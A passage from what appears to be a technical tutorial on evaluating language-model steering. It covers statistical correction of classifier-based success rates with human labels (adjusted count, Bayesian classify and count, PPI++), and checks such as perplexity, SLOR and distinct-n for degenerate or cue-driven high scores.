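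After the shutdown, researchers will still be able to run a new classifier on the archived texts and see where it differs from Perspective. They can use the archive to estimate a and b, or to find the threshold at which the new classifier flags as many texts as Perspective did. They can also compare the 2026 scores for RealToxicityPrompts with those from 2020 to see how far Perspective drifted.

The archive cannot provide a Perspective score for a text written next year, or the score that the 2020 version would have given a text that nobody scored at the time. About a third of its records are human-written posts from Civil Comments, so estimates of a and b from the whole archive may not hold for steered outputs. The scores also don't establish which texts are toxic. A classifier trained to reproduce them would also learn Perspective's mistakes about dialects, identity terms and implicit hate.

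## Correcting classifier counts with human labels

Even a well-chosen classifier mislabels some outputs, so its count is usually too high or too low. To correct the count, researchers can have people label a small random sample of the outputs, often about 100, and use those labels to estimate how often the classifier errs. They can then apply that estimate to the thousands of outputs that people didn't label.

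### The error formula and its inverse

Suppose that a share p of the outputs truly has the target attribute. The classifier detects some of these, in proportion to its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly labels some of the others, in proportion to its false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two groups gives the measured success rate:

measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

In the first section's example, p was 40%, the TPR 90% and the FPR 20%, so the measured rate was 36% + 12% = 48%. Solving the equation for p turns a measured rate back into a true one:

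p = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here that gives (48% − 20%) / (90% − 20%) = 40%, as it should.

This correction dates back to at least 1966, according to *Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016). Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Machine learning researchers call it "adjusted count" and usually cite George Forman's *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (2008). Forman worked at HP, which wanted to track how common different customer-support problems were over time.

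The inversion is unstable when TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, is small. If J is zero, the classifier flags texts with and without the attribute at the same rate, so its count contains no information about p. Otherwise, the correction divides any error in the measured rate by J. An error of 2 percentage points becomes about 3 points when J is 0.7, but 20 points when J is 0.1. The corrected rate can also fall outside 0–100%. With the error rates above, a measured rate of 15% gives a corrected rate of −7%. Rounding this up to zero would hide the probable problem, which is that 20% is the wrong FPR for these texts.

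One remedy is to move the classifier's threshold. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) describes several variants of the adjusted count that do this to get more stable estimates. Stability is thus another reason to choose the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR.

The correction also needs error rates that apply to the steered outputs. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) points out that the correction is valid only if the classifier's error rates are the same on the labelled and unlabelled data, though the share of positives may differ. Because of domain shift, error rates from a film-review benchmark may not hold for steered continuations, so the labels have to come from the steered outputs.

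### Thirty thousand stories and 300 human labels

In *Do NOT Classify and Count*, Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of correction to steered text. They prompted three models to write 10,000 very short stories each. Every prompt contained a title and asked for a positive, neutral or negative sentiment. A story counted as a success if its sentiment matched the request.

Three classifiers labelled all the stories: DSS, a small downloadable sentiment model, and two LLM judges, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-5. Two computational linguists also labelled 100 stories from each model. The table gives the success rate according to each classifier and the linguists.

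| Model that wrote the stories | People | DSS | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 60.9% | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80% | 63.5% | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 59.9% | 70.5% | 74.6% |

All nine classifier counts are lower than the human ones, by between 1 and 26 points. The human figures have margins of error of about 7 or 8 points, but all nine classifier counts are unlikely to be this much lower by chance. Labelling another 10,000 stories with DSS would make its counts more precise without correcting the undercount.

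GPT-5's count for Llama-2-7B shows how the correction works. In the human-labelled sample, GPT-5 detected 70 of the 80 successes, a TPR of 87.5%, and wrongly accepted 1 of 18 failures, an FPR of 5.6%. The corrected success rate is:

p = (74.3% − 5.6%) / (87.5% − 5.6%) ≈ 84%

The corrected rate is about 4 points above the 80% success rate that people found, partly because the published data are incomplete. People labelled 100 stories, but the 80 successes and 18 failures sum to 98, and Mistral-7B's figures sum to 96. The totals are the same for all three classifiers, so the missing stories probably dropped out for a reason unrelated to the classifiers. Among the 98 remaining stories, the human success rate is 81.6%.

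The other part comes from chance in which stories were labelled. GPT-5 accepted 72.4% of the 98 labelled stories but 74.3% of all 10,000, which suggests that the labelled sample contained slightly too few successes. Correcting for this raises the estimate by another 2 points. If the two missing stories were failures that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the corrected rate would be 82% instead of 84%. These differences matter little because the 80% and 84% estimates each have a margin of error of about 8 points.

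### Bayesian classify and count

Saaro and colleagues do not use the inverted formula directly. Their method, Bayesian classify and count, treats p, the TPR and the FPR as three unknowns and looks for values of all three that fit both the human labels and the classifier's count. It builds on earlier work on automatic metrics, including *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022). For Llama-2-7B and GPT-5, the steps are:

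1. Describe what the human labels show about p. With 80 successes and 20 failures, this is a Beta(81, 21) distribution, a curve that peaks at 80% and gives less weight to values further away. Each number is one more than the count because the model starts by treating all values of p as equally likely.
2. Do the same for the error rates. Detecting 70 successes and missing 10 gives Beta(71, 11) for the TPR. Accepting 1 failure and rejecting 17 gives Beta(2, 18) for the FPR.
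3. For any combination of the three values, use the error formula to predict the share of the unlabelled stories that GPT-5 should accept.
4. Compare the prediction with GPT-5's actual count, using the binomial distribution to calculate how probable that count would be.
5. Draw thousands of combinations in proportion to how well they fit all the evidence, and look at the values of p among them. Their average is the estimate, and their spread shows its uncertainty.

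The most obvious combination is a p of 80%, a TPR of 87.5% and an FPR of 5.6%. With these values, GPT-5 should accept 71.1% of the stories, but it accepted 74.3%. With 10,000 stories, chance can explain a gap of only about 1 point, so this combination is extremely unlikely under the model. If p is 82%, the TPR is 89% and the FPR is 7%, the expected share is 74.2%, which fits the count and is still close to what people found in the sample.

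This method roughly averages the human success rate and the adjusted count, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Here both have a margin of about 8 points, so they get about equal weight and the result is near 82%. Combining the two sources of evidence narrows the margin to about 5 points. The method also restricts p to values between 0% and 100%, which rules out impossible answers.

The correction does not model differences between the three requested sentiments, although Saaro and colleagues noticed that the models were worse at writing neutral stories. This does not bias the overall success rate if the labelled sample is random, but estimating the rate for neutral stories alone would require labels and error rates specific to those stories.

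### False certainty and the value of a rating

Uncorrected counts are most misleading in comparisons between models. Saaro and colleagues calculated the probability that one model's true success rate was higher than another's. People's labels gave a probability of 0.85 that Llama-3.3-70B beat Llama-2-7B, and 0.66 that Llama-2-7B beat Mistral-7B. (The counts of 87 and 80 in 100 imply a figure nearer 0.90 for the first comparison, but the contrast with the classifiers is just as strong.)

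| Classifier | Llama-3.3-70B beats Llama-2-7B, uncorrected | Same, Bayesian | Llama-2-7B beats Mistral-7B, uncorrected | Same, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSS | 0.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

DSS put Llama-2-7B ahead of Llama-3.3-70B by 2.6 points. With 10,000 stories from each model, that gap is about twice the margin of error for sampling, so if we ignored the classifier's mistakes, we would be practically certain that the smaller model is better.

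The inverted formula alone turns DSS's counts into 88% for Llama-3.3-70B and 92% for Llama-2-7B, which is still the opposite of the human ranking. However, each estimate now has a margin of more than 12 points, so the ranking no longer looks certain. The Bayesian result favours Llama-3.3-70B because it also uses the human success counts.

To measure how much the classifiers contributed, the researchers calculated how many human labels alone would give the same certainty as each Bayesian estimate, then subtracted the 100 labels they had. The largest gain for the stories came from GPT-5, whose 10,000 ratings of Llama-3.3-70B stories added as much certainty as about 104 extra human labels. DSS's ratings of the same stories added only as much as 28.

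The gain is small because the estimate depends on GPT-5's TPR and FPR, which still come from only 100 human labels. For Llama-2-7B, if these rates were known exactly, 10,000 GPT-5 ratings would be enough to estimate the success rate to within about 1 point. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the two rates exactly, and more GPT-5 ratings cannot reduce it.

More human labels help. In a simulation with 500 human labels, using a classifier as accurate as GPT-5 was equivalent to adding about 480 more. In both cases, a strong classifier roughly doubled the effective number of human labels. This agrees with *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (2023), which used a related Bayesian model and got results similar to those of a purely human evaluation while using half as many human annotations.

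Adding a poor classifier can make an estimate less certain. Saaro and colleagues also tested image generators, which had to draw a requested number of animals. For one generator, the vision-language model LLaVA rejected every image in the labelled sample, which contained 5 successes and 95 failures. Its estimated TPR and FPR were both zero, so the inverted formula would divide zero by zero. The Bayesian model still produced an estimate, but it was less certain than one based on the human labels alone, by an amount equivalent to discarding 33 of those labels.

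### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, is simpler because it doesn't require estimating the TPR or FPR. It subtracts the classifier's success rate from the human success rate in the labelled sample, then adds the difference to the classifier's rate for all outputs. In the Llama-2-7B sample, the success rate was 81.6% by human labels and 72.4% by GPT-5's, a difference of 9.2 points. Adding this to GPT-5's overall rate of 74.3% gives a corrected rate of 83.5%.

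A refinement called PPI++ adds an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (classifier rate on all outputs − classifier rate in sample)

The part in brackets shows whether the classifier's results on the labelled sample were unusual. The value of λ should be large for a good classifier and zero for a useless one, since a λ of zero leaves the human rate unchanged. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone.

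The adjusted count fits the same formula, with λ equal to 1/J. The four estimates below all use GPT-5's ratings of Llama-2-7B and the 98 labelled stories in the published data:

| Method | λ | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 81.6% | 8 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.61 | 82.8% | 5 points |
| PPI | 1 | 83.5% | 6 points |
| Adjusted count | 1.22 | 83.9% | 8 points |

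The adjusted count is no more precise here than the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the classifier's error rates, not to estimate the success rate directly.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order holds in general for large samples. PPI++ with the best λ is the most precise, followed by PPI and then the adjusted count. Maximum likelihood, a standard method that fits p, the TPR and the FPR together, is as precise as PPI++ with the best λ. Bayesian classify and count fits the same three unknowns to the same data, so it should be about as precise as PPI++, and its 5-point margin for Llama-2-7B supports this.

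Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They gave each method human labels for a random tenth of the votes and two LLM judges' opinions on the rest. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with the adjusted count, which is most of the possible range from 0 to 100%.

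Even with PPI++, the judges added little or nothing, since the human labels alone (a tenth of the votes, or 41 to 49 labels) would give an interval about 25 points wide. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, compared with about 0.82 for GPT-5 on Llama-2-7B's stories, probably because judging sentiment is easier than predicting which answer a person will prefer.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless recommends the adjusted count, because it still works when the success rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the outputs under test. For example, the labelled texts might come from an older experiment in which half succeeded, while 80% succeed in the new one. The classifier's TPR and FPR may stay the same, but its average error will change because it depends on the mix of successes and failures. This biases PPI and any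 method that uses the old success rate as evidence about the new one, including Bayesian classify and count.

The drawback of this flexibility is that it requires an accurate judge. According to a formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, a judge that is equally good at recognising successes and failures must be right more than 85% of the time before the adjusted count can give a better estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

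In most steering experiments, researchers can label a random sample of the new outputs, so they should use PPI++ or the Bayesian model. The adjusted count is better kept for cases where the only labels come from a different set of texts and there is good reason to think the classifier's error rates are the same on both sets.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tries to make a weak judge's labels more useful. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. The paper trains a second model to predict where the judge and people will agree, and uses those predictions to filter the judge's labels.

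### Separate labels for steered and unsteered text

A steering result is usually a comparison, and it is tempting to label only the unsteered outputs and use their error rates for both sides. But steering changes the text, and may change how often the classifier is wrong. Imagine a method that fills texts with words such as "wonderful" without making any more of them positive:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
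|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| Steered | 30% | 90% | 25% | 44.5% |

The uncorrected counts show a gain of 13.5 points when there is no real gain. Correcting both counts with the unsteered error rates gives 30% and 49%, which raises the false gain to 19 points, because dividing by J enlarges a false difference as much as a real one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this while comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (J = 0.38).

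The judge was too inaccurate for any method to correct fully. Giving each model its own error rates removed the false certainty from the adjusted count, but its interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval still lay entirely above the true lead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values with its confidence interval. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models. The lack of a clear difference is weaker evidence that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still produced a false gap of 9 points between two almost equal models.

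The PPLM results from the first section have the same problem. Dathathri and colleagues noted that their classifier showed smaller gaps between methods than human raters did, as the error formula predicts. A line through the human and classifier scores for unsteered GPT-2 (19.3% and 52.2%) and full steering (73.7% and 78.8%) implies an FPR of about 43% and a TPR of about 92%. The high FPR is consistent with a classifier that has no neutral option.

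These error rates also predict the classifier's scores for the two partial versions of PPLM to within about 2 points. They fail badly on two rival systems:

| System | People | Classifier | Corrected with PPLM's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% | 110% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned for positivity | 13.3% | 77.8% | 72% |

The classifier was trained on film reviews, and CTRL writes in the style of a review when asked for sentiment, so its texts may have been unusually easy to classify. Side-by-side judging may have affected the human percentages, but it is unlikely to explain the fine-tuned model's gap of almost 60 points.

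In Saaro and colleagues' story test, GPT-5's TPR was much more stable, at 86% to 88% for all three models. Its FPR ranged from 0% to 10%, but each model had only 13 to 20 failures, so the variation could be due to chance. The researchers still advise calibrating each system separately, and a sample of 100 is too small to show that skipping this step would be safe.

Labeling a separate sample for each condition can be expensive. A study of ten methods at five strengths has 50 conditions, so 100 labels for each would mean 5,000 labels. A practical compromise is to choose each method's strength with the classifier, using separate prompts, and then label only the outputs at the chosen strengths and the unsteered baseline. With 100 labels per condition and success rates near 50%, the margin of error for a difference between two conditions is about 14 points from human labels alone. If adding the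 classifier improves precision as much as doubling the number of labels would, the margin falls to about 10 points.

### Collecting the labels

The labelled sample should be random. Checking equal numbers of accepted and rejected texts, as people often want to do, distorts the classifier's error rates. GPT-5 accepted about three-quarters of Llama-2-7B's stories. A sample of 50 accepted and 50 rejected stories would over-represent its misses and make its TPR appear to be about 73% instead of 87.5%. Putting the distorted rates into the inverted formula gives a success rate of 102%.

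An equal split is still usable if researchers weight the groups by their true sizes. In the labelled sample, 70 of the 71 stories that GPT-5 accepted were successes, and so were 10 of the 27 it rejected:

74.3% × 70/71 + 25.7% × 10/27 ≈ 83%

This matches the PPI++ estimate and is easy to explain, because it uses only the shares of real successes among accepted stories and among rejected ones.

The number of labels should not depend on how the results look. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume that researchers choose what to label without looking at earlier labels. Labelling until the new steering method is ahead breaks that assumption and requires a newer statistical method designed for adaptive labelling.

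When several outputs share a prompt, researchers can resample whole prompts, as described earlier, but the margin of error must also account for uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to do this with pairs of review comments grouped by scientific paper. A GPT-5.4 judge decided whether the comments in each pair were similar, and the researchers estimated its error rates from 164 labelled pairs. They then recalculated the adjusted count 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of whole papers and new error rates consistent with the labels. They used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

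Annotators should not know which method wrote a text, since someone who expects steering to work may read a bland sentence as positive. Dathathri and colleagues hid the method and shuffled the texts. They had three people judge each pair and used the majority judgment.

Annotators also need a definition that covers awkward cases. Under Saaro and colleagues' guidelines, annotators label obvious sarcasm by its intended meaning and count a story as neutral when a driver crashes but escapes unharmed. Another team might reasonably call that story negative.

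Having at least two people label every text independently shows how much room for disagreement the definition leaves. Saaro and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 257 of 300 stories, or 86%. The formula for Cohen's kappa, which the previous section introduced, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.76, which implies chance agreement of about 40%. Agreement was weaker in *CTRLEval* (2022), which collected five ratings for each steered text. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works with more than two annotators, was 0.63 for sentiment and 0.62 for topic.

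Saaro and colleagues' annotators discussed the 43 disputed stories and settled on one label for each. The correction needs a single label per story, but the disputed stories are 14% of the sample, which is more than the 6-point gap between GPT-5 and people on Llama-2-7B. A different pair of annotators might have settled enough of these stories differently to change the result. Publishing the original labels lets readers see how much the result depends on the disputes. For example, if both annotators call 72 of 100 texts successes and disagree about another 12, the success rate is anywhere from 72% to 84%.

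All of these corrections treat the final human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators either agree or settle their disputes by a rule fixed in advance. Any mistakes in the labels will carry over into the corrected rate. Suppose 80% of texts succeed and the classifier labels every text correctly, but annotators mislabel 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures. On average, the annotators will count 77% as successes, and PPI will lower the classifier's correct 80% to match.

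## Detecting high scores that do not reflect the attribute

Researchers usually use a classifier to choose a steering strength before anyone has labelled the outputs. At that stage, the score can rise even when steering has failed in one of two ways. The text can collapse into loops or incoherent strings of words and still get the target label. Software can catch much of this text because its statistics are unusual. Fluent text can also contain cues that the classifier rewards without having the attribute. For example, "Nobody called the film wonderful, moving or brilliant" contains three positive words but isn't praise. Fluency measures won't detect this second kind of failure because the text looks normal.

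### Why both failures grow with steering strength

Stronger steering makes the favoured words more likely whether or not they fit. In the earlier DExperts example, a strength of 2 multiplied the weight of "wonderful" by 16, and a strength of 5 would multiply it by 1,024. At low strength, the extra weight affects which of two sensible words the model picks. At high strength, "wonderful" can become more likely than every word that would make sense, and the same can happen at the next token, so the word repeats. Adding large vectors to a model's activations causes similar damage, probably because the activations move outside the range they had in training.

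Braun and colleagues found that as steering strength increased, models summarizing articles first invented facts that suited the attribute, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the attribute in loops, and toxicity steering often produced loops of toxic keywords. A summary with invented happy events would pass both a sentiment classifier and a fluency check because it is positive and reads well, so detecting the inventions requires comparing the summary with the article.

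Because the mix of texts changes with strength, so do the classifier's error rates. Imagine a classifier that labels as positive 90% of fluent positive texts and 80% of collapsed ones. Among fluent texts that are not positive, it wrongly labels 10% at strength 0, and this rises to 15%, 25% and 35% as cue words become more common. For every 100 texts:

| Strength | Fluent and positive | Fluent, not positive | Collapsed | Labelled positive |
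|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 34 |
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 2 | 54 |
| 2 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 72 |
| 3 | 35 | 10 | 55 | 79 |

The classifier score is highest at strength 3, although strength 2 gives many more usable texts. If collapsed texts count as failures, the false positive rate rises from 10% at strength 0 to 73% at strength 3. Correcting the strength 3 score of 79% with the error rates from unsteered text would give (79% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 86%, but the true figure is 35%.

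### How classifiers label collapsed text

In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) studied a model that writes from a "concept code", a list of numbers that represents the attributes of a text. Guiding classifiers predict the attributes from the code. One steering method, classifier inversion, adjusts the code until these classifiers predict the target. The classifiers did predict the target from the adjusted code, but the text the model wrote from it was useless. One output began "class class class Class Class Class Kids".

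The procedure did not keep the code close to the codes of real texts, and the code ended up three to seven times as far from them as codes that worked. When the researchers added a penalty for this distance, accuracy on a small GPT-2 rose from 44%, about chance, to 57%.

An external classifier should expose such a failure, but it assigns a label even to broken text. The main test used restaurant reviews with four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. Guessing would get 42.5% right on average. With Llama 3.2 1B, classifier inversion scored 41.3% over 39 combinations of targets. On one other combination (negative, male, American, present tense), it scored 64.2%, although the text was still incoherent. The classifier tended to label broken text as negative, male and present tense, which happened to match three of the four targets.

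Many steering tests steer toward only one target, so they can count broken text as success. If a classifier labels all broken text positive, a method that produces only broken text scores 100% when every target is positive, but 50% when half the targets are negative. Researchers can catch this error by steering in both directions. They can also run the classifier on shuffled words or repeated neutral words to learn which label it gives broken text.

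Default labels do not explain every high score on broken text. In a sentiment test on Llama 3 8B, one external classifier scored classifier inversion at 91.6% and another scored it at 50.0%. Bing and Shao attribute the higher score to a default label of positive, but their own breakdown contradicts this. The classifier that gave that score agreed with the target for 100% of the positive texts and 83% of the negative ones, whereas a classifier that labeled everything positive would get every negative text wrong. More likely, the broken text contained sentiment words that only one classifier detected.

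An LLM judge can answer that a text shows no attribute at all. Bing and Shao had Claude Opus 4.7 rate 60 texts, 20 from each of three methods, on sentiment, cuisine and tense:

| Method | Attributes matched, out of 3 | Fluent texts, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion | 0.80 | 0 |
| Code of one real review | 1.90 | 16 |
| Average code predicted for the target attributes | 2.45 | 20 |

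Random guessing would match about 1.2 attributes. Classifier inversion scored only 0.80 because many of its texts expressed nothing the judge could match. With only 20 texts, that difference is barely larger than chance would produce, but the difference between 0 and 20 fluent texts is beyond doubt. Nine of the failed texts were repetitive loops or jumbled words. The other eleven were grammatical but incoherent or off the subject, including fragments that resembled city news. A check for repetition alone would have missed these eleven.

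### Finding misleading cues

Any method that searches for text a classifier scores highly risks finding text that scores well because of cues rather than the attribute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect for general answer quality. The researchers trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judgement, and then optimised a language model against the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. A sentiment or toxicity classifier used as a reward could fail in the same way, since it also only approximates human judgement.

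High scores deserve particular suspicion when a method steers through vocabulary. Tallini and colleagues' method, LocUS, restricts steering to directions associated with words such as "terrible" and "great". They acknowledge that it only suits attributes that show up in word choice. Their sentiment scores come from a classifier that may respond to the same words.

One check is to find the words that steering made much more common and insert them into unsteered texts without changing the texts' meaning. "The hotel is opposite the station" might become "The Wonderful Hotel is opposite the station". If the positive rate jumps, the words alone could explain part of the steering effect. Deleting the words from steered texts is a weaker test, because taking "wonderful" out of a sincere compliment removes some of the attribute too.

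### Perplexity, SLOR and distinct-n

The most common automatic check for collapse is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text:

perplexity(S) = exp(−ln p(S) / |S|)

Here p(S) is the probability that the model gives to text S, and |S| is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Word soup has a high perplexity, but so does good writing with unusual words. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, allows for this by comparing p(S) with p_u(S), the product of the tokens' probabilities without any context:

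SLOR(S) = (ln p(S) − ln p_u(S)) / |S|

A higher SLOR is better. Distinct-n measures variety instead:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

"Good film good film good film" contains five two-word sequences but only two different ones, so its distinct-2 is 0.4.

Loops can score very well on the first two measures. For example, a text might repeat one word 20 times. If the word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without context, and the model gives each repetition a probability of 80%, the perplexity is about 1.7 and SLOR is 6.4. Ordinary text with equally rare words and a perplexity of 20 has a SLOR of 3.9. SLOR corrects for rare words, but repetition still improves the score, as it does with perplexity.

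Avrahami and Nachmani showed the effect on real outputs by damaging the reference texts that steer their model toward positive sentiment. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the resulting outputs from 1 to 5. These are six of the eleven kinds of reference they tried:

| Reference text | Labelled positive | Fluency | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 97.3% | 4.2 | 0.74 | 18.3 |
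| Sentiment changes midway | 46.7% | 3.9 | 0.76 | 20.7 |
| Grammatical gibberish | 37.3% | 3.4 | 0.57 | 6.8 |
| All words shuffled | 61.3% | 2.2 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Highly repetitive | 84.0% | 2.1 | 0.23 | 3.5 |
| Half the words removed | 45.3% | 1.8 | 0.26 | 5.4 |

With highly repetitive references, the classifier still labeled 84.0% of the outputs positive, and their perplexity was the lowest of all. Those labels may be correct, since repeated praise is positive, but few people would call such text a success. Across all eleven kinds of reference, more fluent outputs tended to have higher perplexity, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, so selecting for the lowest perplexity here would favor some of the worst text.

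Zhou and colleagues had the same problem in *Steering Without Breaking* with LLaDA, the diffusion model used in that test. Perplexity and an LLM judge's fluency ratings agreed well on three other models, but on LLaDA the correlation was weak and had the wrong sign. When they steered several attributes at once, one method lowered average perplexity from 7.1 to 4.3, while fluency fell from 3.56 to 2.30. They therefore relied on the judge for LLaDA, which matched the human consensus on 73% of fluency ratings. Most of the disagreements were in the middle of the scale, so the judge is better at spotting ruined text than at ranking two decent methods.

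It is sensible to treat perplexity as suspicious when it is far below or far above that of unsteered text. Distinct-n also needs checking for unusually low and unusually high values, because repetitive loops lower it and incoherent strings of words raise it. In Bing and Shao's experiment with GPT-2, distinct-2 was highest, at 0.50, for the collapsed text, and fell to about 0.30 as the penalty for straying grew stronger.

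Lorandi and Belz compared perplexity and SLOR on their sentiment systems and concluded that the two metrics rank the systems very differently. The table ranks the nine systems against each other. The chat models were given an instruction but no examples.

| System | Perplexity | Rank | SLOR | Rank | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 17.0 | 1 | 13.2 | 1 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 29.9 | 2 | 12.9 | 3 | 0.33 |
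| Llama 2 70B | 46.8 | 3 | 12.9 | 2 | 0.32 |
| DExperts | 64.9 | 4 | 11.9 | 6 | 0.56 |
| Prior CTG | 74.6 | 5 | 12.0 | 5 | 0.39 |
| GeDi | 98.9 | 6 | 11.6 | 7 | 0.63 |
| DisCup | 117.5 | 7 | 11.4 | 8 | 0.53 |
| CAT-PAW | 128.8 | 8 | 10.7 | 9 | 0.34 |
| Falcon 40B | 1,910.9 | 9 | 12.7 | 4 | 0.33 |

In this version, only Falcon changes rank much. The measures appear to disagree more in the paper because its ranking includes each chat model three times: without examples, with examples, and as an average of the two. The rank correlation between the measures is 0.39 across all 13 entries, but 0.97 without the chat models.

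Lorandi and Belz suggest that Falcon's perplexity is so high because the scoring model assigns low probability to good but unusual text. A few extreme outputs could also explain it. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 200,000, the average is about 2,020. SLOR uses logarithms, so one such text hardly changes its average. Reporting the median perplexity would help distinguish between these explanations.

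Perplexity and SLOR can both miss a lack of variety. In the topic test, CTRL ranked first on both measures, yet its distinct-2 was 0.04, compared with at least 0.31 for every other system. Lorandi and Belz take the high SLOR as a sign that CTRL's text was fluent despite its low variety, but text that loops would also produce a high SLOR and a low distinct-2. So would near-identical texts for different prompts, because Lorandi and Belz calculated distinct-n over many outputs together. CTRL's long outputs probably lowered its distinct-2 as well, since longer texts repeat more word sequences. Calculating distinct-n within each text, at equal lengths, would show whether the texts loop, and calculating it across texts would show whether the system keeps writing the same thing.

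### Combining quality with success

The fullest way to report steering success and text quality is a curve that shows both at every steering strength. It requires no decision about how much loss of quality is acceptable, but it may not identify a single best method. Zhou and colleagues compared steering equally at every generation step with an adaptive schedule that concentrates steering on the steps where the attribute forms. The adaptive schedule gave better quality in 82.2% of comparisons at equal classifier confidence, but higher confidence in only 46.7% of comparisons at equal quality. Reporting only one of these percentages would give a very different impression from reporting only the other. They may differ because confidence levels off near its maximum, where tiny differences in confidence go with large differences in quality.

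The usual alternative is to set a quality limit in advance and choose the most successful steering strength that meets it. Zhou and colleagues generated 200 texts at each of 20 strengths and required perplexity below 100 and fluency of at least half the unsteered level. These limits are much stricter for some models than for others. The unsteered perplexity of MDLM, a small diffusion model, is 46, so it can roughly double before reaching the limit, while LLaDA's can rise fourteenfold. The fluency limit is very loose for MDLM, because its unsteered text scores 2.32 on a scale whose lowest score is 1, which puts the limit at 1.16.

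They also applied the limits unevenly. On MDLM and SEDD, another small diffusion model, they exempted the competing activation-steering methods from the perplexity limit because those methods produced high perplexity at any strength. On a fourth model, DREAM, their own methods averaged between 1.34 and 1.69 for fluency when steering several attributes. The limit was 1.88, half the unsteered level, so some of the chosen strengths must have broken it. If no strength meets the limit, it is clearer to report that the method failed.

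Even a limit that researchers apply consistently can decide which method wins. Here are two imaginary methods at three strengths:

| Strength | A: success | A: perplexity | B: success | B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 25 | 45% | 30 |
| Medium | 70% | 38 | 65% | 48 |
| High | 72% | 55 | 90% | 75 |

A beats B by 70% to 65% with a perplexity limit of 50, but B beats A by 90% to 72% with a limit of 80. Neither limit is obviously wrong, so someone who chose the limit after seeing the table could pick the winner.

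Avrahami and Nachmani's results for long texts have the same problem. They compared schedules for steering a 512-token text. Constant steering made 72.0% of texts positive at a perplexity of 142.4. A parabola-shaped schedule reached 61.3% at 100.8, and a schedule that changed steadily along the text reached 51.6% at 80.2. Constant steering ranks first if the perplexity limit is 150, the parabola if it is 110, and the steadily changing schedule if it is 100, which the parabola exceeds by only 0.8.

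Tallini and colleagues set their limit at twice the unsteered model's perplexity, so it adjusts to each model. But they measure perplexity on Wikipedia articles, so a steered model could stay within the limit even if its own writing repeats itself. The limit also affected a comparison between two versions of LocUS that steered Llama 8B away from positive sentiment. The full version left 11.9% of texts positive, and a simpler version left 7.0%. The researchers explain that the full version's perplexity rose faster with steering strength, so the limit ruled out its next strength setting.

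A third approach combines success and quality in one score. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, has an LLM judge rate each output from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contains the target concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

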